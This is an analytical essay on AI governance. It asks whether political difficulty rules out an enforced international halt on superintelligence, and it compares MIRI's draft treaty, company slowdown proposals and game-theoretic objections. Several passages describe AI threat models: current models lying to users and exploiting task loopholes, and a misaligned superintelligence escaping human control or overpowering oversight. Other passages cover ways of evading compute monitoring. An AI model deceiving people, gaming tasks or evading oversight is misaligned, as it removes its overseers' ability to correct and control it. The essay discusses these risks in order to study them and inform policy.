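# Whether political difficulty can rule out an AI governance proposal when no workable alternative exists

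## The proposals and the objection that they are politically impossible

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties and company rules meant to steer the development of artificial intelligence. One of the most drastic proposals is an enforced international stop to work on more capable general AI. A common objection is that governments will never agree to it. Supporters reply that this would be a good reason to drop the proposal if something easier could prevent the harm the stop is meant to prevent, but that nothing easier can. How strong this reply is depends on some facts about AI and on what people mean by a workable measure.

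### Superintelligence, and why the argument turns to chips

The proposed stop targets superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build it. The main fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems and, at worst, humanity dies out. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in December 2025 of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case, according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

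The worry starts with how developers make these systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can then read the weights to learn what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or directly give the model a goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve this before someone builds superintelligence, and note that they have not yet stopped current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The survey records opinions about something nobody has seen, but their case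 does not require confidence that catastrophe will happen. They think a one-in-ten chance of extinction is already far more than governments tolerate from, say, the nuclear industry.

Proposals to slow or stop AI development usually target computing hardware, because software is easy to copy and hard to monitor. Advanced AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate that chain. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a small city, so satellites can find them. Hiding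 one in a mountain would not help much, because running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would take about twenty tanker trucks of fuel every day, by the same page's rough arithmetic.

This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. According to an essay in Persuasion, the resources needed for superintelligence could within a few years become too small to monitor.

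### Halting, slowing, or making the race safer

A halt here means an enforced international stop to work that advances general AI capabilities, lasting until development can proceed safely. Its supporters differ on how much AI work it would stop. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that a ban would leave other AI development free to continue, and that only slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the extinction threat. *If Anyone Builds It* says that because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". These positions would require quite different things of governments, so judging whether "a ban" is politically possible requires knowing which one is being proposed.

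A managed slowdown is an international agreement under which capabilities keep rising, but only to limits that the parties set and verify together. Slowing down gained some powerful supporters in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to The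 Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

At the end of November, OpenAI set out its own version in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for shared standards for companies, with evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people and each further capability threshold open only to developers who have shown adequate safeguards. Of the company proposals, only the last part of Amodei's is international. The essay AI 2040: Plan A starts at the international level, with the US-Chinese "verified slowdown" that Axios' *First look* (2026) described.

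Incremental measures try to make the AI race safer without stopping it. They include disclosure laws, audits and the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for the largest developers, all with Anthropic's support. Even these measures take time, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. By mid-2026 Amodei had concluded that transparency rules were no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he also wanted mandatory outside testing for a few dangerous abilities and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model.

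### MIRI's example agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their report sets out a halt as a treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents, so the dispute can focus on a specific proposal.

The United States and China lead the coalition. They are the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under the Council handles daily inspection and standard-setting. Other countries join later, and the arrangement must eventually cover all of them in some way. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

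The draft's central rule limits the scale of training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that go into training a model. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Existing models may not receive more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the rule would forbid training on a scale that was already routine in 2025.

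A limit on computation would be hard to enforce unless governments knew where the chips were. They would therefore have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a forbidden run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be impractically slow. The same chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, which leaves smaller unreported runs as a weak spot. To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power-use data, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. It would track new chips from the factory.

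The draft also restricts some research, a measure that Scher and colleagues themselves call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include it because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had once taken about eighty times as much computation. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to spread training over scattered machines, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Verification would mean monitoring people through interviews, whistleblower channels and ordinary espionage, which Scher and colleagues think is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

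Members could impose sanctions on a country that builds superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, take targeted cyber or military action against it. The halt might last for decades.

MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. MIRI's *Summary* sketches a gradual path. The two governments begin by jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they start tracking chips at home. They open secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test verification methods together only after these steps, and a binding agreement takes effect last. The early steps are in effect incremental measures, and a government could take all of them without ever intending to halt anything. This makes it a little hard to say whether the halt is politically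 possible, since part of the path to it plainly is.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to put such an agreement in place does not yet exist, and they kept that admission in the abstract when they published the work in conference proceedings in July 2026. On the technical side, they believe the agreement would suffice "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could weaken it. If they are right, waiting for the politics to improve could mean that the agreement is no longer enough by the time it becomes possible.

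### What the objection says, and the claim against it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

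Most of Amodei's reasons support the claim that a halt is undesirable rather than infeasible. The prospect of AI curing diseases is a reason not to want a halt, but it has no bearing on whether governments could agree to one. His point about authoritarian states is more relevant to feasibility, but it assumes that those states would not stop, which is itself in dispute.

The charge of infeasibility also applies to more proposals than the people who make it may intend. A Council on Foreign Relations article quotes Anthropic's account of what a "meaningful slowdown or pause" would require. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. A slowdown should be easier to sign than a pause because the parties give up less, but it is not obviously easier to check, since inspectors would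 have to enforce a limit that changes over time.

The supporters' answer can take the form of a short argument, where M stands for whatever measure is under discussion:

1. Without some measure, the risk is unacceptable.
2. Only M would lower the risk enough.
3. M is difficult, but not impossible.
4. So difficulty alone is no reason to drop M.

Scher and colleagues fully accept the first two claims, with a halt as M; they call preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution". Miotti also accepts the second. Amodei accepts something like the first but rejects the second, because he thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He also rejects the third.

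If its premises are true, the argument shows that M shouldn't be rejected solely because "that will never happen." People on both sides tend to read more into this conclusion than it supports. It doesn't establish that governments should adopt M, which would require weighing M's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several for their own agreement: lost benefits from AI, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, and losses for industry and markets. Nor does it establish that everyone worried about superintelligence should work only on M. A campaigner could accept all four lines of the argument and still spend most of the week on an audit bill because an hour of that work achieves more.

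### Two senses of "workable"

The second premise is often stated more loosely as the claim that there is no workable alternative to M. "Workable" here can mean sufficient or politically feasible. A sufficient measure would lower the risk enough if governments adopted it and everyone obeyed. A politically feasible measure is one that governments could be brought to adopt and keep.

Whether there is "no workable alternative" to a halt depends on what "workable" means. California, for example, requires AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If "workable" means that a proposal would prevent the danger, this law is not a workable alternative, because a company could obey it and still build a system it cannot control. The halt is then the only workable option, if MIRI is right about what it would achieve, and the argument succeeds. If "workable" means that a proposal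 can be enacted, the claim is false, because California has already passed its law, while it is doubtful that a halt could be enacted.

Both speakers may agree on every fact about both measures. The mistake is to switch between readings of "workable". A supporter of a halt does this by rejecting each rival as insufficient, then defending the halt without asking whether anyone could adopt it. An opponent makes the same mistake by rejecting the halt because it could not pass, then praising a rival without asking whether it would suffice. It is safer to reserve "workable alternative" for a different measure that is both sufficient and politically feasible. The uncomfortable consequence for supporters of a halt is that no measure, including the halt, may meet both conditions. "No workable alternative exists" would then be true but would give no reason to expect the halt to succeed.

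### Adoption, durability, compliance

People who call a proposal "politically impossible" may also be making quite different predictions about what would go wrong. One is that governments will never sign. MIRI replies that people say this about many policies until it suddenly stops being true, perhaps after a crisis or a surge of public support. That is a fair point, but it relies on policies that eventually passed. Many others never gained political support, and in its reply MIRI gives no way to tell in advance which kind a halt is.

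Another prediction is that governments will sign an agreement and later leave it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. A halt that may have to last for decades is very vulnerable to such withdrawals. MIRI's draft requires a departing country to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters as it leaves. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Each of these measures makes it harder to leave the agreement, but probably also makes governments less willing to sign it.

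A government may also stay in a treaty and cheat. Cheating can lead to withdrawal, as when Washington left the missile treaty and gave Russian violations as its reason. Punishment does not always work either. UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it quit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a government which understood the threat would have no motive to rush ahead, because its own leaders would die too. If so, governments that share MIRI's view of the risk would sign a ban, stay in it and obey it. But a government that put the danger at two per cent, or trusted its own laboratories more than its rival's, would still have a motive to cheat. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges elsewhere that a government that sees home-grown superintelligence as a strategic asset would be among the most likely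 to break a ban.

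## The case that difficulty is no veto when nothing else would work

Supporters of a halt think a modest measure against superintelligence, such as an audit law, would provide almost no safety. For them, the fact that a legislature could pass such a law this year is therefore little reason to prefer it to a worldwide ban, even though some governments would refuse the ban and others would break it.

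### Why a partial ban might achieve almost nothing

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the clearest version of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. The essay appeared in April, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and much of it explains why such attacks are futile as well as wrong. The reasons they are futile apply equally to lawful measures that reach only part of the industry.

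In most campaigns, partial success is worth having. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves the planet a little cooler than it would have been. Yudkowsky describes such returns as "roughly linear with the effort you put in". He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everybody's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths. The delay would be less than 5%, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. If superintelligence is five years away and progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, losing 5% of them would postpone it by about seven weeks.

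The industry would also replace most of the companies and people it lost. Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, so if a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy that company's share of the chips. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the laboratory he heads, Google would replace him. No single researcher holds the crucial secret either, and if one fails to discover something, another will discover it a few months later.

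Yudkowsky argues that removing data centres from one country would not help either, because a superintelligence in Iceland could kill people in a city with no data centres. He would let willing customers use a product that endangers only them, and would leave products that harm bystanders, such as cigarettes, to local law. But he thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet calls for a treaty. He made this point to people who were proposing a national ban on new data centres, and they later added a bar on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He concludes that a ban on superintelligence has to be "effective everywhere" to accomplish anything.

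The argument assumes that nothing useful happens in the time gained. That is reasonable for seven weeks, but much less obviously so for the six months that a pause by the United States alone might gain, by MIRI's own estimate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that the United States could stop development at home first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt, with its sacrifice showing that it was serious. A domestic pause wouldn't be enough by itself, but it might persuade other countries to negotiate. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as "essentially zero time", and any rule with gaps as worthless. She called this a bad mental habit, though she allowed that she might be being unfair.

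Yudkowsky's standard also counts against his own proposal. If stopping 5% of research is worth nothing, a treaty that stops 95% may not be worth much more, since the remaining 5% could still produce the AI he fears. He points to nuclear weapons, which some pessimists of the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring. Governments greatly slowed their spread without one. But he says slowing won't be enough for AI, and he estimates that North Korea has around 50 bombs.

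Because the halt focuses on chips, it can tolerate a little cheating. Inspectors could miss a hidden project that was too small to matter, but as algorithms improve, a project would have to be smaller to be harmless.

### MIRI's argument by elimination

Barnett and Scher, who work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compare the halt with other directions governments might take. They describe four scenarios and rate each on four dangers: loss of control, misuse of AI by terrorists and other malicious people, war between great powers, and "lock-in", meaning a lasting global dictatorship or some other harmful situation that nobody can undo. The ratings are their own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each scenario.

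| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, with an "off switch" | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop dangerous AI work everywhere once they decided to. A halt gets a low rating for loss of control because nobody would build a system that could escape control until researchers knew how to make one safe, which might take decades. It gets a medium rating for lock-in because whoever controls the world's AI chips could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher think such abuse is less likely if many countries enforce the same rules together than if one country wins a race and then imposes a halt on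 the rest.

In the US national project, the US government takes growing control of AI development, tries to reach superintelligence before China, and uses it to gain an advantage that no other country can challenge. Its advocates hope that America could then keep everyone else's AI safe too. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, any of which would defeat the plan, such as China pulling ahead or Russia threatening nuclear war to stop the project. Their deepest objection is to the speed. Developers need to move slowly to notice and solve problems, and a country in a race would end up solving "only the easiest problems". Winning wouldn't help if the resulting system had goals of its own, because it would then hold the power its makers wanted.

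Under light-touch regulation, which is roughly what existed when Barnett and Scher wrote, companies decide what to build and governments mostly leave them to it. Barnett and Scher think this can't last, because governments will want more control once AI can help design new weapons. While it does last, they expect foreign states to steal the leading models and companies to release highly capable ones openly, which would put biological weapons within reach of more people. Some supporters of this path hope that defensive technology will keep up, but Barnett and Scher doubt it, since a biological weapon looks much easier to make than to defend against. Light-touch regulation also does nothing about a system that its own developer can't control, and MIRI treats this as the most important objection in its 2026 summary of the paper.

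The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by destroying data centres, and fear of this would keep both from going too far. Barnett and Scher are quite unsure how this would play out. Each side would have to detect a forbidden project and disrupt it before it succeeded. Laboratory security would need to keep out terrorists but still let in rival spies. An attack could escalate into war, and the victim might learn from each attack how to defend itself better. Even if the two governments stopped trying to dominate each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

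A fifth possibility is a single international laboratory that builds superintelligence carefully on everyone's behalf. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this too. It argues that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can, and that the laboratory would still need a ban everywhere else to give it time. The laboratory's leaders would also have to refuse thousands of tempting proposals over several decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. They recall that the operators at Chernobyl abandoned their disastrous test three times, then went ahead when a fourth retreat would have been embarrassing.

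That worry is sensible, but it also applies to a halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials would have to rule on medium-sized training runs and defend the limits for just as long, against the same promises of cures and wealth. They would at least start from a prohibition, whereas a laboratory's staff would think their job was to build things. Barnett and Scher are more open to a cautious joint project after a halt has provided enough time.

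An argument by elimination has to consider every plausible option, and this one gives little attention to a managed slowdown between the United States and China. Barnett and Scher discuss it in only a few sentences, as one of three possible endings to the light-touch scenario. They object that nobody can reliably tell a system with dangerous goals from a safe one, so no agreement could forbid dangerous systems while broadly allowing progress on safe ones. The objection is serious, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both since proposed versions of a slowdown, and a comparison made today would have to include it as a separate option.

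### Uneven standards and shared interests

When Grace wrote in 2022, many of the people most worried about extinction were working on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rather than trying to stop AI. Grace captures their attitude in an imaginary conversation. One group proposes to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness", works on it for 15 years, and gives up. Others then ask whether it might be worth trying to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The first group replies that they may be arrogant, but they aren't delusional enough to think they could coordinate that many people.

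She argues that people shouldn't "apply such different standards of ambition" to slowing AI and to building it safely. She doesn't claim that slowing AI would work, and her first guess about whether to try is only a strong "probably". But she thinks it is far from obvious that coordination is much harder than building a machine able to take over the world, and making it safe, before anyone else builds an unsafe one. Societies also hold back valuable technologies more often than people assume. By her account, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

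The people she criticises could reasonably be hopeful about a technical breakthrough and gloomy about a treaty, because a small team can attempt the breakthrough without anybody's permission, while a treaty needs the consent of governments that may not share the team's fears. The charge of inconsistency also gives no reason to expect that coordination will succeed, since a person can become consistent by giving up on both. The charge is stronger against people who treat difficulty as disqualifying only when it is political. Amodei, for example, calls a pause infeasible but believes that companies can build very powerful AI safely, although nobody has done that either.

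Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that agreement is less far-fetched than it sounds. He thinks a ban would serve every state's interest, since no country gains from a technology that "could overpower the security forces of any government", whether a rival builds it or its own companies do. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international ban. Members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any outsider that tried to build it. He points to support from people who agree on little else, such as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

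Miotti concedes that a treaty is "a tall order" when the US government has so little interest in international cooperation. He answers that people were just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because several countries built nuclear weapons even though they haven't used them since then, and with superintelligence the dangerous part is building it.

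The appeal to self-interest is stronger, but like the similar argument on If Anyone Builds It, it works only on governments that already accept the view of the risk behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a state might recklessly go ahead if it put the chance of killing everyone at only 5%, though they think that estimate is badly wrong.

### From "nothing else works" to "this works"

Even if partial measures achieve little and every other strategy ends badly, it doesn't follow that a halt would succeed, because there may be no strategy that works. A patient may have good reason to try a fourth treatment after three have failed, but those failures are no evidence that the fourth will cure her.

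*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written in October 2025 by a reader with a background in social science and national security, takes roughly this position. The reviewer was unsure about extinction, but put the chance of something very bad at 10% or more and would "instantly" press a pause button that had no side effects. Yet the reviewer rejected the book's actual proposal, writing that "A treaty cannot do the thing they ask" and comparing it to a homeowners' association responding to a drug cartel war with a stern resolution.

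When a commenter asked for an alternative, the reviewer had none, and suggested that a more realistic political analysis might have produced a book called "Everyone's Going to Die". The only measures that seemed equal to the threat were a world government, or forcing everyone who knew how to build AI into seclusion and hunting down those who refused. The reviewer doubted that either would work. Another commenter replied that a few great powers could agree to destroy any data centre they couldn't monitor, which would take far less effort than a world government. That may be true, but the powers might still not agree to do it.

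In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) test a method for checking whether people understand their decisions about advanced AI well enough, using the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a hard case. They read the book as arguing that current techniques can reach superintelligence, that the result won't be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower any oversight, and that the first failure would be final. Together these claims support the conclusion that building superintelligence would be catastrophic. A decision to sign a treaty needs two more claims: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. They write that the book argues for these "far less fully".

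They also identify options that the book's framing leaves out. The book assumes a collective decision, which excludes steps that one country might take alone, and it assumes that developers will keep using present training methods, although some researchers are looking for safer ones. The criticism seems fair to the book, which, according to the semi-outsider review, acknowledges that international cooperation is outside its authors' expertise. It is less fair to MIRI's work as a whole, because Scher and colleagues have since described how a treaty would operate.

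The four-scenario comparison has the same gap. Barnett and Scher describe at length what could go wrong while Washington attempts the national project. They list difficulty among the drawbacks of a halt, but their low ratings are for a halt that governments have already achieved and kept. An appendix includes its political and technical feasibility among their assumptions. A government deciding what to attempt would also need to count the risk of failing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lasting halt left a 5% chance of catastrophe, a failed attempt left 50%, and an attempt had a one in ten chance of succeeding. The overall risk of trying would be a little over 45%, so the rating for a successful halt is a poor guide to the risk of attempting one.

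Scher and colleagues reply that they are offering an end goal, and that they want a text ready for when leaders decide to act. They think the United States and China could then bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure to those that joined and imposing sanctions on some that didn't. They also think the two countries could together suppress any AI development that remained outside the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if the leaders of the major powers sincerely feared for their own lives and made this clear, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't defy them. Yudkowsky responds to the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny by saying that nobody knows this with enough confidence to conclude that everyone should "lie down and die instead".

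This puts the burden of proof on the opponents, which is reasonable if the alternative really is extinction. Doubt alone shouldn't then rule a measure out. But most of the reply assumes that Washington and Beijing are already convinced. Barnett and Scher themselves call winning over the key decision makers "the most difficult hurdle" to building even the off switch. According to *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, officials in Washington who fear extinction from AI can't solve the problem unless far more officials, there and abroad, get involved.

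### The judgement about alignment

The argument for a halt depends most on the claim that nothing else would lower the risk enough. That claim rests on a technical judgement that nobody will learn to make superintelligence safe without many more years of work. On this view, the national project would fail largely because the winner couldn't control what it had built. The joint laboratory would fail because its members wouldn't know how to make superintelligence safe either, and the managed slowdown would fail because inspectors couldn't recognise a safe system. If two extra years of careful research were enough, at least one of these alternatives might work.

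Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of alignment as an assumption and refer readers elsewhere for the full argument. A Lawfare review names it as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclusively settle. The other two are whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

The other dangers could hardly support the case on their own. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive them, and say the main motive for a halt is worry about misalignment and AI takeover. Without the column for loss of control, the halt would still have the best ratings in Barnett and Scher's table, but decades without progress would be much harder to justify when a narrower measure might contain the remaining dangers.

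If the judgement about alignment is true, milder measures will probably fail. But governments have a motive to agree to a halt only if they believe it, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it an open question whether world leaders will. Leaders could go on doubting a real danger until it was too late.

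## The case for letting political odds decide where effort goes

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence still think campaigners should put little effort into seeking a halt to its development. Money, staff time and politicians' goodwill are limited, and whatever goes into a treaty campaign can't go into other measures. A measure protects nobody if no government adopts it. They would therefore rank measures by how much each would reduce the risk, multiplied by the chance that governments adopt it.

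The ranking weighs a measure's difficulty together with its benefit, so a halt with poor odds could still come first if it would do far more good than anything else. If Yudkowsky is right that partial measures achieve roughly nothing, the halt easily ranks first, because even a small chance of safety is worth more than passing a measure that barely helps. The halt loses its place only if some easier measure would also lower the risk a fair amount.

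A campaigner also has to ask how much the work would change the odds. One more lobbyist adds little to a bill that will pass anyway, while an unlikely treaty might deserve years of work if that work made it noticeably more likely. Opponents of the halt think its odds would also be hard to improve, because campaigners would have to change minds in Beijing as well as in Washington.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies something like this ranking. Out of countless proposals, it picks two that seem both somewhat politically realistic and somewhat effective. In the first, the government would restrict what American companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. In the second, companies would hold new models back for longer to test them. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months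 behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone without losing its lead. If that is right, a fairly strong measure needs only one government's consent, which is a large advantage when proposals are ranked by their political odds.

### If the halt isn't workable either

Opponents can also answer the claim that a halt has "no workable alternative" by arguing that the halt may be unworkable too. A measure that lowers the risk slightly does less than a successful halt would, but it may be the best option available if a halt won't happen.

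In 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong made a similar argument in reply to Yudkowsky's essay. The critic agreed that violence against AI researchers is wrong and futile, and that a misaligned superintelligence would probably be catastrophic whoever built it, but denied that a treaty could prevent the catastrophe. Other readers disputed most of the critic's reasons.

The critic thinks treaties restrain only governments that had little motivation to break them. North Korea signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built a bomb. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in exchange for written guarantees from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. A reader answered that 21 years passed between North Korea's signature and its first nuclear test, so the treaty may have achieved something. A delay that long would be very useful to AI safety researchers,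 but it would reassure Yudkowsky less, because he thinks a single successful violation would be fatal.

Another objection is that leaders won't be frightened enough. Both sides in the Cold War expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas many people think somebody can win the AI race. The critic thinks they are probably wrong, but governments act on what they believe. Most governments did little about climate change even after scientists agreed about it, and with AI, the evidence that would convince everyone might arrive too late. Readers replied that climate scientists never predicted extinction, and that most security officials have so far thought about autonomous weapons and surveillance rather than machines that could replace humanity. Officials might react very differently once they took the possibility of replacement seriously. That is a fair answer to the climate comparison, but it doesn't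 explain how anyone would persuade them.

The critic also doubts that the great powers would enforce a treaty, because they tend to make large threats and then back down. A reader offered the decades of sanctions on Iran as a counterexample. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the same reader admitted that a treaty between nuclear powers with reasons to cheat is a hard problem.

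A country might also spread its training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers, which satellites couldn't pick out, and a ban on large clusters would encourage researchers to find methods that need less hardware. The reply was that training requires fast connections between machines, and that a project using even 1% of the world's ordinary processors should be easy to detect. This helps with today's methods but does less to address the search for more efficient ones, which the reader agreed was a real concern.

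Finally, the critic thinks a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because the most careful developers would obey it and authoritarian states would not. From 1975 until the early 1990s, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. A reader thought that even a flawed treaty would gain at least a decade, because China would need that long to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap between the two countries suggests that a decade is much too long.

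The critic has no better solution and proposes a wider, more desperate search for one, which also has unknown odds. A reader objected that safety research often makes AI more capable, as when training models on people's ratings of their answers led to ChatGPT. The reader added that policy and advocacy have received 10 to 50 times less money than technical safety research. If that is even roughly right, a treaty's odds are poor partly because so little has been spent on improving them.

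### An argument that pausing is irrational

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes further than the critic, arguing that no rational government could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. The paper claims that a pause needs four conditions and that none of them holds.

Players in a repeated game can keep cooperating because anyone who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. For this to work, the contest would have to continue indefinitely. But a country might reach a level of AI capability at which its rivals had to give in, and after that nobody could punish it. If the chance of somebody reaching that level in period *t* is *p*ₜ, the chance that nobody ever does is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ₜ), which stays above zero only if the *p*ₜ add up to a finite total. At a steady 2% a year, for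 example, the chance that nobody had reached that level would be about 36% after fifty years and would keep falling towards zero.

Governments would also need to be able to verify compliance. The essay argues that they couldn't, because a research programme can look exactly like safety work or narrow AI until it crosses the threshold. A country could win the AI race in secret, whereas one that uses a nuclear weapon reveals itself within minutes.

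Pausing would then have to be rational even though nobody knows how likely the other side is to cheat. The essay applies minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is the difference between what a player got and what the best choice would have brought. A government that pauses could be dominated forever by a rival that secretly builds superintelligence. A government that cheats could be caught and face sanctions or military strikes. The essay treats the first loss as far larger, so the rule favours cheating.

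The last condition is that uncertainty should favour caution, as it does for a mountaineer who waits because the slope might avalanche. But a government that waits risks losing its sovereignty if a rival is dishonest, and it has no way to measure that rival's honesty.

A commenter argued, as *If Anyone Builds It* does, that the cheater may lose too, and added that time spent learning to control such systems improves the chance that anybody wins. The essay's author answered that this makes the prize a lottery, that inspectors still couldn't tell safety work from cheating, and that the most reckless governments would be most likely to cheat. The last point is a good one, but if cheating might kill everyone, the cheater's worst regret is no longer sanctions, and minimax regret no longer clearly recommends cheating. In a footnote, the author similarly concedes that the comparison is contestable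 if the punishment is nuclear war.

The condition about time also seems too demanding. A halt has to last only until development can proceed safely, and enforcement is meant to lower the yearly chance of a breakout. A 2% chance each year would still be alarming, but it would be a reason to strengthen enforcement and wouldn't make the agreement pointless.

The essay also doesn't provide the low odds that a ranking needs. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, and it would lead governments to refuse a pause only if they actually reasoned that way. Many governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it provided no inspectors to check compliance. They may have found that easier because nobody expected biological weapons to give anyone permanent control of the world.

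The author tentatively suggests tying American and Chinese AI development together by opening the United States to Chinese firms, so that the two countries approach superintelligence jointly. This proposal faces the same political difficulty as the halt, because Washington would have to agree to it.

### Moving Washington

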